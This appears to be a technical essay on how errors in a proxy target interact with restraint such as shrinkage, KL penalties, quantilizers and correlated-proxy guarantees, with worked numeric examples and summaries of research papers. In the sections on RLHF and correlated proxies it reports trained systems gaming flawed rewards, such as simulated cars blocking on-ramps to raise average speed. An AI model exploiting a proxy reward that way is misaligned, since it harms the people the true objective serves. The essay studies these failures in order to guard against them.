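The farmer's estimate of the benefit of fertilizer was right on average. Suppose instead that all the test plots lie on poorer soil than the rest of the farm, and that poor soil responds more strongly to fertilizer. The estimate is then too high for the farm as a whole, and adding more plots on the same soil doesn't correct it. This is a target error, and it is easy to include in the formula for a shrunken estimate.

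Measure everything from the default again, but let θ now be the true target and *b* the target error, so that readings average θ + *b*. The variance of a reading is still *s*². If the estimate is *c* times the reading, its expected squared error against the true target is

(*c*(θ + *b*) − θ)² + *c*²*s*².

Suppose θ = 1 and *s*² = 0.25, and the plots either overstate the benefit (*b* = +0.5) or, on rich soil, understate it (*b* = −0.5). A farmer who doesn't know about the soil will choose the best factor for the proxy target, which by the earlier formula is 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

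| Target error | Factor | Error against proxy target | Error against true target |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1 (no restraint) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| +0.5 | 0.9 (best for the proxy) | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| −0.5 | 1 (no restraint) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 (best for the proxy) | 0.125 | 0.625 |

Shrinkage does better against the proxy target in the second case, where it halves the error. But the estimate there was already too low, and shrinkage lowers it further, so the true error rises by a quarter.

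Both effects shrink toward zero as the amount of data grows. With a hundred times as many plots, the proxy's best factors are 0.999 and 0.990, and the true errors are 0.251 and 0.257. In the limit, the factor is 1 and the error is *b*², or 0.25, in both cases.

A little shrinkage helps if the slope of the true error at *c* = 1, which is 2[*b*(θ + *b*) + *s*²], is positive. The noise term *s*² always raises this slope. The bias term *b*(θ + *b*) raises it if the proxy target overshoots the true target, as seen from the default, and lowers it if the proxy target falls short. With *b* = −0.5 the two terms cancel, so the best factor is 1. With less noise, the best factor would be above 1.

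### The same data with different truths

The factor that minimizes the true error is θ(θ + *b*) / ((θ + *b*)² + *s*²). The table gives its value for three farms whose readings all average 1.5.

| True target | Target error | Best factor, *s*² = 0.25 | Best factor, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 1.33 |

If the noise has the same distribution for all three farmers, so do their readings, including any they hold out. Cross-validation therefore leads all three toward a factor of 0.9, which is right for only one of them.

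The third farm needs a factor above 1, which an ordinary penalty or an early stop can't provide. Ridge regression would need a negative penalty. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) includes a case where the true coefficients in the new population are twice those in the training population, and the best λ is negative. A change in the inputs alone can be less harmful. If the coefficients stay the same and favor no direction, cross-validation on the training population can still find the best penalty for the new one.

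Suppose the first farmer has some results from the main fields and picks the factor that predicts them best, which is 0.6. This reduces the true error from 0.50 to 0.10. With unlimited data, a factor of two thirds would remove the error entirely. This works only because the results from the main fields showed that the plots overstate the benefit. A farmer with θ = 1 and *b* = −0.5 who copied the factor of 0.6 would have a true error of 0.58, which is worse than with no restraint.

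Someone who knows the error can also correct it directly. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) does this for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for training language models, in tasks where a program checks the answers. Suppose the checker passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones. A correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the difference is 0.7 instead of 1. Subtracting 0.2 from every reward and dividing by 0.7 restores the averages to 1 and 0.

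This correction multiplies the signal by 1.43, whereas shrinkage would reduce it. It removes bias but roughly doubles the variance of the reward for a given answer, the reverse of the usual tradeoff. It also requires the checker's two error rates, which can't be determined from its verdicts alone.

### An error at right angles to the goal

When there is more than one quantity to choose, an error in the target can point in a direction unrelated to the goal. Suppose the farmer is choosing how much nitrogen and potassium to add, and the best change is two more units of nitrogen and no more potassium. The test plots happen to be short of potassium, so the estimates from them average two more units of nitrogen and one more of potassium.

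Write *g* for the best change and *b* for the extra unit of potassium. The two are at right angles, with |*g*|² = 4 and |*b*|² = 1. Let *s*² be the combined noise variance of the two estimates. As before, the extra profit from a change *x* is *g*·*x* − |*x*|²/2, which is at most 2. If the farmer makes a fraction *c* of the estimated change, the average true profit is

*c*|*g*|² − ½*c*²(|*g*|² + |*b*|² + *s*²).

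The potassium adds to the cost but not to the benefit. The best factor is

*c* = |*g*|² / (|*g*|² + |*b*|² + *s*²),

so the squared target error has the same effect on the best factor as extra noise.

| Noise variance | Factor | Average true profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (no restraint) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 (best for the proxy) | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.67 (best for the true target) | 1.33 |
| 0 | 1 (no restraint, best for the proxy) | 1.50 |
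| 0 | 0.8 (best for the true target) | 1.60 |

The factor tuned on the proxy helps here, but it reduces the amounts too little, and it goes to 1 as the noise disappears. The best factor stays at 0.8, but with no noise it adds only 0.1 to the profit. Every factor reduces both nutrients in the same proportion, so at 0.8 the farmer adds 0.8 units of potassium instead of 1 and 1.6 units of nitrogen instead of 2. Leaving out only the potassium would bring the full profit of 2, but the farmer would have to know that the potassium was the mistake.

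*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes a similar error in a reward model. The reward is α times an output's true quality plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature that raters happened to favor. A weaker KL penalty amplifies the spurious part.

Weakening the penalty amplifies the true part of the reward as well as the spurious part. Suppose the reward is α times quality plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature, and the two are independent and normal with variance 1 under the base policy. Training with a penalty of weight λ then raises average quality by α/λ and the average spurious feature by (1 − α)/λ. With α = 0.8, the increases are 0.8 and 0.2 at λ = 1, and 1.6 and 0.4 at λ = 0.5, and their ratio is four to one at any λ.

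Whether a stronger penalty helps therefore depends on whether the spurious feature does any harm. If the feature is harmless, the penalty only lowers quality. If its harm grows with the square of the shift, as it does for potassium, some restraint is worthwhile. Gans recommends a larger penalty when a developer can't apply preferences after training, because it limits both the effect of a misspecified reward and the loss when users' objectives differ from the one used in training.

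In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so a reward model's errors could often be nearly at right angles to the correct direction. Those errors aren't random directions, but one experiment found a similar pattern. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic, adding errors of controlled size and direction to correct rewards. For a given amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones. Both kinds of error weakened the updates in the correct direction and added a bias nearly at right angles to it.

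Those two effects call for opposite adjustments, and they can cancel. If the farmer's plots had indicated one unit of nitrogen instead of two, along with the unneeded unit of potassium, the best factor without noise would be exactly 1, because the nitrogen shortfall is as strong a reason to go further as the potassium is to stop earlier.

### Treating an unknown error as variance

A farmer may suspect a target error without knowing its direction. Suppose that *b* has mean zero and variance *v* over farms of this kind, whatever the value of θ. Averaged over those farms, the true error with *n* readings is

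(1 − *c*)²θ² + *c*²(*v* + *s*²/*n*),

and the best factor is

*c* = θ² / (θ² + *v* + *s*²/*n*).

Uncertainty about *b* acts as a second variance that doesn't shrink as *n* grows. As data accumulate, the best factor therefore approaches θ²/(θ² + *v*) instead of 1, so some restraint should remain however large the sample is.

Suppose *b* is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5, so *v* is 0.25, and take θ = 1 and *s*² = 0.25 as before. With one reading, the best factor is 0.67, which reduces the average error from 0.50 to 0.33. With unlimited data, the best factor is 0.8, which reduces the average error from 0.25 to 0.20. The error is then 0.04 on farms where the plots overstate the benefit and 0.36 on farms where they understate it. Each farm has only one *b*, so persistent restraint reduces the average error but increases the error on farms where the plots understate the benefit.

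In practice θ is unknown too, so the analyst replaces θ² in the factor with τ², the variance of true effects. The result also depends on *b* being unrelated to θ. If proxies tend to understate large effects, the best factor is closer to 1 and may exceed 1.

The spread of *b* has to be estimated from cases where someone later learned the truth. Some studies of childhood cancer compare patients on a new treatment with past patients instead of a randomized control group. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* covers 48 randomized comparisons, in which control groups did 3.8% better than anticipated on average and 73% of them beat expectations. A study that relies on past patients will therefore tend to overstate the benefit of a new treatment, however many patients it includes.

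The average error is easy to subtract, but the error varied widely between trials. Some control groups did more than 10% better or worse than anticipated, so the paper warns against simply adding 3.8% in an individual case. Under the formula above, one would subtract the average and treat the remaining spread as *v*. If *b* had a standard deviation of 6%, and true treatment effects varied around zero by the same amount, the best estimate from even an unlimited study would be half its corrected result. The observed spread would overstate *v* because it also includes sampling noise from the control groups.

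### Averaging raters

Developers often try to improve a proxy by asking more people, or more models, to rate each output. Suppose *m* raters each score an output *r* times. Every score is the true value plus a bias *b* that all raters share, a bias of the individual rater's own, and fresh noise. If the individual biases are independent with mean zero and variance ν², and the noise has variance *s*², the expected squared error of the average score is

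*b*² + ν²/*m* + *s*²/(*mr*).

If *b* = 0.5 and ν² and *s*² are both 1, one rater who scores once has an error of 2.25. Averaging a hundred scores from that rater reduces the error to 1.26, while averaging one score from each of a hundred raters reduces it to 0.27, almost all of which comes from the shared bias.

A rater's individual bias is sampling noise if the developer keeps adding raters, but target error if the developer relies on that rater alone. Comparing two raters' scores can expose an individual bias, but not one they share.

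Shared errors often vary from item to item, and then they appear as a correlation between raters. If each rater's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*m*.

Adding raters doesn't shrink the first term, so *m* raters are equivalent to *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models acting as judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges, and at that correlation no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges tended to err in the same direction, with about half of their mistakes on those items coming from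 overuse of the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of items.

Using more varied judges does not fully correct a wrong target, because the judges can still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten judges and found them worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

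Ignoring this correlation leads to too little restraint. If true scores vary as much as a single judge's errors do, a developer who treated nine judges as independent would multiply their average by 0.9 to shrink it. With a correlation of 0.391, the right factor is 0.69.

### Averaging rollouts

Reinforcement learning also averages over the model's own attempts. The current policy produces complete attempts, called rollouts, and a reward function scores them. An algorithm then estimates the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how reward errors affect this estimate in REINFORCE, a basic algorithm of this kind.

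If the reward errors are independent noise with mean zero, the estimated gradient is still right on average. The noise adds variance, but that variance falls in proportion to 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of rollouts. A systematic error in the reward behaves differently. Let *B* be the total reward error that the policy collects in an average rollout, and let ∇*B* be the rate at which *B* changes with the parameters. The expected squared error of the estimated gradient is then

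*V*/*K* + |∇*B*|²,

where *V* is the variance of the estimate from one rollout. If *V* is 100 and |∇*B*|² is 1, the error is 2 with 100 rollouts and 1.01 with 10,000. More rollouts only make the algorithm follow the wrong gradient more exactly.

Only the part of the reward error that differs between behaviors is harmful. If every step earns the same undeserved bonus and all rollouts have the same length, *B* doesn't depend on the policy and ∇*B* is zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) makes a related point about reward models. These models usually learn from people's choices between two outputs, which show only differences in reward, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes nothing.

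Timor and colleagues also ask whether to buy many cheap, noisy reward labels or fewer accurate ones. If the noise has mean zero, the best price per label is the one that minimizes price times noise variance, regardless of the budget. For example, if doubling the price cuts the variance by less than half, the cheaper labels are better.

If cheap labels are also biased, the better choice of labels depends on the budget. Suppose a rollout with cheap labels costs 1 and has a *V* of 100 and a |∇*B*|² of 1, while a rollout with careful labels costs 10 and has a *V* of 50 and no bias. With a budget of 100, the cheap labels give an error of 2 and the careful ones an error of 5. With a budget of 10,000, the errors are 1.01 and 0.05. The careful labels are better when the budget exceeds 400.

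### Does a limit on KL divergence repair the proxy?

Liu and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a form of regularization that helps "when the reward model is noisy or misspecified". Collecting more preference data of the same kind reduces the noise, which weakens one reason for the penalty, but it doesn't fix misspecification. Any restraint that protects against misspecification should therefore stay.

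Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a KL limit is "a last-resort hedge". It limits the damage a bad proxy can do but "does not repair the proxy itself", so the developer is still maximizing the wrong reward. The right-angle case supports their argument, since scaling by any factor leaves the ratio of potassium to nitrogen unchanged.

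Their alternative starts from the assumption that, for each prompt, the rewards may be wrong by a total of up to δ across all possible responses. They choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose relative to the best policy for any rewards within that range. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, to which the proxy gives rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Their solution then assigns these probabilities:

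| Allowed error δ | Response scored 3 | Response scored 2 | Response scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 6 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 33% | 33% |

At δ = 2, always choosing the top response has a worst-case regret of 1, and the mixture reduces this to 0.75. As with the prior over *b*, how much to hedge depends on how large the target error could be.

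This method targets errors in the proxy more directly than a KL limit does, but it doesn't correct the proxy either. The response with the highest proxy reward always receives at least as much probability as any other, even if it is the worst of the three. Wang and colleagues also prove that their method is at least as good as a more pessimistic one if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, but always choosing the top response would then be even better.

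Wang and colleagues tested a version of the method on a small language model, using a second reward model to measure quality. Quality peaked during training at 1.43 above the starting point, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, another common algorithm. Averaging several reward models gave a smaller gain, 0.94. The training objective included no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't compare the method with one. They also used outside information to set the initial δ, comparing the proxy's scores with those of a stronger reward model on a small set of prompts.

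## Guarantees for restraint against a systematic error

A prior over target error, as in the last section, protects the farmer on average over many farms but can increase the error on a particular one. Some theorems instead cover every error within a stated limit, without assuming that errors are random or average out. Using them requires knowing the limit, which is a fact about the true target.

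### Sampling from the top of a base distribution

Jessica Taylor devised one such method, the quantilizer, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that the base distribution might produce.

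Suppose that some actions have a hidden cost, a harm that the proxy leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that this cost stays limited. A quantilizer drops the actions below the cutoff and scales up the rest, so it picks no action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base does. If *D*(*a*) is the base's probability of action *a*, *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's, and the hidden cost *C*(*a*) is never negative, then

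Σ*Q*(*a*)*C*(*a*) ≤ Σ[*D*(*a*)/*q*]*C*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × the base's average hidden cost.

If the base's hidden cost averages 0.01, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has an average hidden cost of at most 0.1, even if every costly action has a top score. If the costs are unrelated to the scores, the average stays at 0.01.

The table assumes that proxy scores under the base are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the true value is the score minus the hidden cost.

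| *q* | Average proxy score | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best at a *q* of about 0.03. If the base's hidden cost averaged 0.5 instead, the best *q* would be about 0.57.

Among strategies with the same worst-case guarantee, the quantilizer gets the highest proxy score. The guarantee depends on *t*, the largest factor by which a strategy raises the probability of any action. All of the hidden cost might belong to that action, and the strategy's average cost would then be *t* times the base's. A limit on KL divergence doesn't cap *t*, which is why it could fail under the conditions of the heavy-tail theorems. In the earlier example, a policy with a divergence of only 0.02 produced errors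 above 10,000 a billion times as often as the base policy. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could produce them at most ten times as often.

The proof fails if the proxy can also leave out benefits. Suppose half of the base's actions are 100 units better than their scores and half are 100 units worse, so the average hidden harm is zero. If the worse half has the higher scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 chooses only from that half and loses 100 units. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee. If no hidden benefit exceeds *c*, the quantilizer still has a guarantee, but the limit on its loss rises by *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

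MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One problem is that choosing from the top tenth can make an action ten times as likely as under the base distribution, and these factors multiply over successive choices. After ten separate choices, a particular sequence of actions can be ten billion times as likely. If the harm comes from the combination of actions, the limit has to apply to whole plans instead of single steps.

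Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training them to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. On all three, the quantilizers got more true reward than agents that maximized the proxy. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's condition on hidden benefits, but it had only 380 recorded games to imitate, so even the top eighth contained fewer than 50.

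### Stopping when the path turns too far

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from geometry. It studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is the dot product of this list with the list of rewards. Each reward function is therefore a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and the measures that policies can produce fill a solid shape with flat faces.

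An optimizer that climbs the proxy as steeply as possible first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face of the shape, it must turn and follow the face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may be more than 90° from the true reward's direction, in which case the true reward falls and the proxy is overoptimized even without sampling noise.

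Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, and the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy. The angle between the step and the true reward could then be as large as φ + θ. If that sum exceeds 90°, the step would lower at least one possible true reward within θ of the proxy. This happens when cos φ < sin θ, where cos φ is the step's proxy gain per unit of distance, divided by the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as this ratio drops below sin θ. Everything in the rule except θ comes from the proxy and the environment.

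With θ = 30°, the optimizer stops once the proxy rises less than half as fast as it would on a straight path. It would therefore take a step at 50° to the proxy (cos 50° ≈ 0.64) but not one at 70° (cos 70° ≈ 0.34). If the true reward, like the proxy, can rise by at most 1 per unit of distance, a unit step at 70° could change it by anything from −0.17 to +0.77. The optimizer still stops there because the rule depends only on the worst case.

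Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with random true rewards and proxies at various angles to them. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of cases, and stopping early could help only in those. Stopping by the rule prevented every fall, but it also lost true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10% in randomly generated worlds to about 44% in a grid with a cliff along one edge.

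The researchers had created both rewards, so they could calculate the angle. A developer who sets θ too high stops earlier than necessary but still avoids any fall, while setting it too low may, in the worst case, work no better than using no restraint.

### Correlation under a base policy

A proxy usually seems reasonable because it correlates with the true target under ordinary conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalizes this by calling a proxy *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r* > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount.

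They illustrate this with a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of traffic. The true reward is based on total commute time and the proxy on average speed. In typical human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the cars to maximize average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely and drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so the correlation under ordinary driving gave no information about the effect of doing so.

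The theorem limits how much harm such a departure can do. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy minus *r* times the true reward then has a variance of 1 − *r*² under the base policy. A new policy can raise the average of this difference only by visiting some states and actions more often than the base policy and others less often. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rise is at most the difference's standard deviation times √χ². Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is found by taking the ratio of each new visiting frequency to the old one, subtracting 1, squaring, and averaging over the base policy. Rearranging gives

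true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √χ²].

Suppose half of the base policy's outputs have proxy scores one standard deviation above the average and half have scores one standard deviation below it, and let *r* be 0.8. A policy that produces only the high-scoring half has a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, so its true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations.

The theorem motivates maximizing the proxy minus a penalty of √(1 − *r*²) times √χ². Staying with the base policy scores zero on this objective, so the best policy scores at least zero and cannot have a lower true reward than the base policy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which another policy would raise both the proxy and the true reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement for any policy.

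Chi-squared divergence rises much faster than KL divergence when rare outputs become common. The policy that produced errors a billion times as often has a KL divergence of 0.02 but a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

In tasks with many steps, the guarantee also depends on which frequencies the penalty compares. Developers usually compare how likely the new and base policies are to take each action in a given state. Suppose the base policy has a 1% chance per step of moving from a good state to a bad one that it can't leave, and the new policy has a 2% chance. Their action probabilities are nearly the same, but after 100 steps the base policy has a 63% chance of having reached the bad state and the new policy has an 87% chance. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee that the true reward won't fall. Their own penalty compares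 how often the policies visit each state and take each action there. For a chatbot that writes a single response to each prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

Their experiments support this. In simulated blood glucose control, where the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Training without restraint lowered it to −599.0. The usual KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, about the same as the base policy, while the chi-squared penalty on visits to states and actions gave −47.6. In an experiment with language models, the true reward was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.37 for the base policy, so the choice of divergence made little difference there. For each method, these figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally can't measure.

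### The worst reward with the same correlation

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every possible true reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the base policy. They identify which of these rewards would be worst for a given policy, then look for the policy that does best against its own worst case.

In standard units, the true reward is *r* times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance 1 − *r*². Let *g* be the proxy gain. Part of the change in visiting frequencies, with a squared size of *g*², follows the proxy and can't affect the average remainder. Only the rest can, which gives

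true gain ≥ *rg* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²).

In the two-group example, *g* and χ² are both 1, so the last term is zero and the guaranteed gain is 0.8 instead of 0.5. This is also the exact gain, because a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy must have the same average in both groups.

The next table shows what happens when a policy keeps only the top-scoring share of the base policy's outputs, as a quantilizer does. The proxy scores are normally distributed, and *r* is again 0.8.

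| Share kept | χ² | Proxy gain | True gain if the errors are independent and normal | Guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues | Guarantee of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 3 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.75 | 1.40 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 1% | 99 | 2.67 | 2.13 | −4.13 | −3.62 |

If the errors are normal and independent of the true reward, harder selection always helps, as it did with the 100 candidates. But the guarantees have to allow for errors concentrated in the outputs that the policy keeps. With errors like that, keeping only the top tenth is unsafe, even with a correlation of 0.8.

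Neither guarantee covers states and actions that the base policy never visits, where the worst-case reward is unbounded. Avoiding them is hard in practice because developers have to estimate visit frequencies with a neural network. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited some of them because its network was undertrained. More training reduced the problem. They also proved a bound on the estimation error that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

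Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those from the earlier method and were competitive on the true reward. To set *r*, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose *r*. Their procedure is practical because it doesn't use the true reward, but for the same reason it can't show how strongly the proxy and true reward are correlated.

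### The base has to be acceptable

These guarantees limit how much worse a policy can be than its starting point. If the base policy's hidden cost averages 5, the hidden cost of a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could average 50. Even a policy that is no worse than the base policy may be unacceptable if the base is a language model that often gives dangerous advice. The stopping rule has the same limitation, since it prevents the true reward from falling along the path but doesn't ensure that the starting policy is good. However, Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the base policy is close to the best possible policy, a policy with a positive guarantee is at least as close.

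A base can also be too narrow. A quantilizer that draws on human actions can never choose an action that no human would take, however good it is. A broader base allows more improvements but probably includes more harmful actions, which raises its hidden cost.

### Evidence about the limit

The base's hidden cost, the angle and the correlation all depend on how the proxy relates to the true target, so proxy data alone can't determine them. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a developer who learns a reward from data might estimate the angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of data. This estimate accounts for sampling noise but not for mistakes that the raters share. They also suggest having experts judge the true reward directly, which avoids this problem.

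Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation between the two rewards is at least 1 − ε. They add that ordinary supervised learning can make this error small. But the theorem applies to error against the true reward, and training and testing only measure error against the labels.

A developer can get the necessary evidence by auditing a random sample of the base policy's outputs with a trusted method. Suppose each output either causes a hidden failure or doesn't. If 300 sampled outputs contain no failures, the base policy's failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 fails at most 10% of the time. To lower that bound to 0.1% with the same *q*, the developer would need about 30,000 audits without a failure. That many audits may be practical for short answers,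 but not for outputs that take an expert a day to check.

Estimating a correlation can take fewer audits. If the proxy and the trusted scores have a correlation of 0.8 across 100 audited outputs, and both are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. The developer can safely use the lower end, which raises the weight on √χ² from 0.6 to about 0.69. With 10,000 audits, the interval narrows to between 0.79 and 0.81, but the weight stays near 0.6. More audits make the estimate more precise, but they raise the correlation only if the developer also uses them to correct the proxy.

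### Why more proxy data doesn't remove the restraint

Tuning on held-out data, which works for ridge regression, would remove restraint that protects against target error.

Suppose the true reward has variance 1 over the base policy's outputs. Each rating adds independent noise of variance 1, and the raters also share an error that varies between outputs with variance *v* and is unrelated to the true reward. A proxy that averages *n* ratings of each output then has a correlation with the true reward of

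*r* = 1/√(1 + *v* + 1/*n*).

The table gives the weight √(1 − *r*²) that the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues assigns to √χ².

| Ratings per output | Weight with no shared error | Weight with a shared error of variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.45 |

As the ratings accumulate, the restraint disappears if there is no shared error, as it does in regression, but falls only to 0.45 if there is one. The angle in the stopping rule behaves similarly, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle and √(1 − *r*²) is its sine. A quantilizer's *q* depends on the base's hidden cost, which more precise proxy scores don't change.

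Held-out ratings can't show which column applies, as with the three farms whose readings all averaged 1.5. A developer who uses them to tune the penalty will therefore follow the first column and, with enough data, end up with almost no penalty, even if the raters share an error.

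## When a later optimizer exploits the bias that regularization added

A penalty that works well for prediction can cause trouble when someone later uses the fitted model to choose actions. Held-out cases come from past practice, so they mostly test the model on actions that people usually took. An optimizer that searches the model for better actions may settle on ones that people rarely took, where the penalty has the most influence on the predictions. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this can produce a large predicted improvement where no improvement is possible. ("Winner's curse" is another name for the optimizer's curse.)

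### A benefit that ridge regression creates

The example can be read as an agency that sends refugees to one of two cities, A or B. Each refugee has a score *x*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is *bx* plus noise in either city, so no assignment can raise the average outcome. In the past, the agency assigned people at random but sent nearly all of them to B.

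The analyst doesn't know that the city is irrelevant and fits a model in which the effect of *x* can differ between cities. Let *t* be 1 for B and 0 for A. The inputs include *x* and the product *tx*. For refugees in B, *tx* equals *x*, so their data determine only the sum of the two coefficients, which has to be about *b*. A ridge penalty splits the effect equally, because *b*/2 and *b*/2 have the smallest sum of squares of any pair that adds up to *b*. The difference between the coefficients is a weak direction, and ridge shrinks it almost to zero.

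The fitted model predicts *bx* in B, which is correct, and *bx*/2 in A, which is not. For refugees with negative scores, A now looks better, so the assignment that maximizes the predictions sends them to A and everyone else to B. The average predicted outcome is

*b*/√(2π) − *b*/(2√(2π)) = *b*/(2√(2π)),

or about 0.2*b*. The first term comes from the refugees with positive scores and the second from those with negative scores. The true average is zero under every assignment, so the whole predicted gain is false.

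Suppose *b* and the noise variance are both 1, and 100 of 10,000 past refugees went to A. With λ = 1,000, the coefficients are about 0.50 and 0.45. The model's expected squared error in predicting outcomes under the old practice is 1.005, close to the minimum of 1. Yet the predicted gain from the new assignment is 0.18.

### Why the usual checks miss it

Testing the model's accuracy on held-out refugees doesn't expose the error, because only one in a hundred of them went to A. Refitting the model on new data doesn't expose it either, because ridge splits the effect the same way each time.

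Sample splitting fails for the same reason. An analyst can choose the assignment with one model and evaluate it with another, trained on separate data. This removes an optimizer's curse that comes from pure noise, since the two models have independent errors. But here both models have the same bias, so the second also predicts the false gain. Random assignment and a correct model family don't prevent this, since the example has both.

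Bastani and colleagues prove that prediction error and the differences between fits can go to zero as the sample grows, while the false gain stays above a limit of *b*/(3√(2π)), about 0.13*b*. In their proof, city A becomes rarer as the sample grows, and the penalty is much heavier than prediction requires. If *m* past refugees went to A, the coefficient on *tx* averages about *b*λ/(*m* + 2λ). With *b* = 1, the best λ is 2. The coefficient then averages 0.02 if 100 refugees went to A, and the false gain nearly disappears, but it still averages 0.25 if only 4 did.

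A well-tuned penalty is therefore risky mainly for options that people have rarely tried. Real problems can have many such options, because even a city that has received many refugees may have received very few with a particular combination of age, language and education.

The direction of the error depends on which model the penalty shrinks toward. If the analyst had coded A as 1 and B as 0, the same data and penalty would have produced a false gain of only 0.003, because ridge would have pulled the model toward an equal effect of *x* in both cities, which is correct here. If the score had mattered only in B, the same pull would have hidden most of a real benefit from sending low scorers to A.

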